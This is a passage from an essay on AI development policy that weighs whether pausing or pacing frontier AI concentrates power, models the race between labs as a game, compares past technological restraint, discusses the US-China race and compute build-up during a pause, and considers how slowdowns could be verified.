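LeCun mainly fears that a few companies will control what everyone learns, and limits on AI could make this worse. According to the Axios column that Ya Libnan reprinted, Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who founded the decentralised AI project SingularityNET, has long argued that advanced AI will be safer if many people build and run it than if one company or government does.

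Observers with little else in common suspect that calls for pacing AI development serve the leading laboratories' interests. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the calls may be sincere but would also help those laboratories strategically. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's proposals as part of a long effort to strengthen the company's market position through talk of safety.

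They are right that some rules favour big companies. An audit that costs $5 million takes 1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but half the revenue of one earning $10 million. Legislators can exempt small developers, and New York's law reserves most of its duties for the largest ones. Exempting companies from competition law so that they can agree to slow down is more dangerous, because they could also use their meetings to keep prices high. Newton suggests that a waiver for safety work might still be useful enough to outweigh the fear that it would let the leading companies gather more power.

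Whether a delay concentrates power depends on whether it applies to a model's release or to its developer's own use. If testing delays only the release, the developer has a powerful tool that nobody else has, and its advantage grows the longer the test takes. A delay before internal use reduces that advantage, because it holds back the company with the strongest model while its competitors catch up. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind in security skills, as the AI Security Institute found, slowing the leaders by two months could remove a large part of their lead.

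LeCun has a strong objection to restrictions on open models and a good one to long secret tests. He has much less reason to object to Amodei's waiting period, which would mainly restrict companies he distrusts. An unrestricted race doesn't spread power evenly either, because the leading company may pull further ahead if AI speeds up AI research.

### Whether rivals would stop

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa put the chance of a slowdown at zero. He thought even American rivals would refuse, and that China was less likely still to agree. A few months later, the leaders of the biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, but they have so far done much less than they recommended.

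Axios calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, but whether it is one depends on how much a company fears the result. The table gives hypothetical benefits for a company choosing whether to pace or race.

| The company's choice | If its rival paces | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 8 | 2 |
| Race, ignoring the danger to itself | 10 | 4 |
| Race, counting that danger | 6 | 3 |

A company that ignores the danger gains 2 more by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival does. A law with a penalty greater than 2 would change its choice, but promises wouldn't. A company that counts the danger prefers to pace if its rival does, because it then gets 8 from pacing and 6 from racing. It should pace whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is above one in three. That company needs good evidence about what its rival is doing more than it needs a penalty.

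Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argued similarly in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that if whoever builds the most powerful AI is likely to die with everyone else, winning the race is worthless, and it makes no sense to speed up merely because somebody else might. Her reasoning works only for people who think the danger is high. Huang and Sacks don't, so they can reasonably think the race is worth winning.

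Grace also collected cases of people declining valuable technologies. Scientists almost everywhere have avoided cloning humans and genetically altering babies, even though no worldwide treaty forbids either and a country that pursued them might gain an advantage. China imprisoned a Chinese scientist who had edited babies' genes. Research on cooling the planet by blocking sunlight has gone slowly for similar reasons.

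Some of the restrictions on her list were unwise. For about thirty years, American regulators didn't allow human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills around 500,000 people a year. The list shows that restraint is possible, but optimists could use parts of it to show the harm restraint can do. AI may also differ from the technologies on the list. Hardly anyone was waiting to buy a human clone, but AI companies have many millions of customers, as well as investors who expect to be paid back. Nuclear power may be the closest comparison, because it was worth a great deal of money and several countries still gave it up, though others kept building reactors.

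### The race with China

Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on chip exports. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so only an agreement with China would allow enough time. They disagree largely about how long safety research needs. If a few extra months are enough, the United States can take them without an agreement and still keep its lead.

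By a rough calculation, if China is four to seven months behind, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would use up about two months of the American lead by the time AI can automate AI research, and perhaps five months by the time it can do most office work. But a country that learns partly by copying would also slow down if it had less to copy, so the lead might shrink by less than the whole delay.

Some signs of cooperation have appeared since Beijing dismissed the September appeals. Amodei says the White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The think tank IFP wants the two governments to use their existing talks to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. The Fudan analysis is suspicious of Anthropic, but it also says an agreement could last only if both countries took part. These signs don't make a treaty likely soon, but they do mean people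 can test the prediction that China will never agree, and testing it would sacrifice much less than stopping first.

A race can also be dangerous in ways that a lead doesn't fix. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can move faster by skimping on safety. Adding more teams made a disaster more likely. Letting the teams learn how capable the others were also raised the risk, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks. The result suggests that inspectors should report whether a rival is keeping its promises, but not how good its models are.

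### What builds up during a pause

Chip factories would keep running during a pause on training new models. Suppose that each year the computing power available for training grows fourfold and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful. After a one-year pause, developers could train a model with 4 × 3 = 12 times as much effective computing power as their last one. After three years, they could use 1,728 times as much. They might then jump to a much more capable model without first studying the ones in between, which would undo much of the safety benefit the pause was meant to provide.

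This is one of the best objections to a halt that covers only training. It is much weaker against a short wait, because the same growth over 75 days is a factor of about 1.7, and developers could keep training in the meantime.

A government can reduce the jump by also limiting chips or research, as Scher and colleagues propose, though this restricts more. It can also end the halt gradually. If it let training runs double in size every two months, a twelvefold increase would take about seven months, and developers could test each model along the way. The build-up might also be smaller than in the example, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they weren't allowed to use them for training. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for such catch-up jumps in other technologies and found none. That is mildly reassuring, although few technologies have had an ingredient that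 improves as quickly as computing power does.

### Checking that others have slowed down

An agreement between rivals is of little use if either can break it undetected. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly's website, state legislators asked the laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify. How hard verification would be depends on what the companies agreed to.

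Large training runs are fairly easy to spot now. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days needs about 13,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and they would use roughly as much electricity as 15,000 American homes. But as algorithms improve, training an equally capable model will take far fewer chips, so a halt that relies on counting chips gets harder to check every year. Governments would need to use the early years well or accept increasingly intrusive inspections.

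A waiting period is hard to check from the start, because no satellite or electricity meter can show which model a researcher is consulting. Checking it requires someone inside the company. METR, which had such access at Anthropic, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Without that access, outsiders would probably not have learned of the disagreement. But Anthropic had the right to redact the evidence, so everyone else has to take METR's word for much of it.

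Rival companies in one country could probably accept such an arrangement, since a regulator can protect their secrets and punish leaks. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other station inspectors in its leading laboratories. An agreement between them would probably have to begin with chips, buildings and power lines, which inspectors can count from outside.
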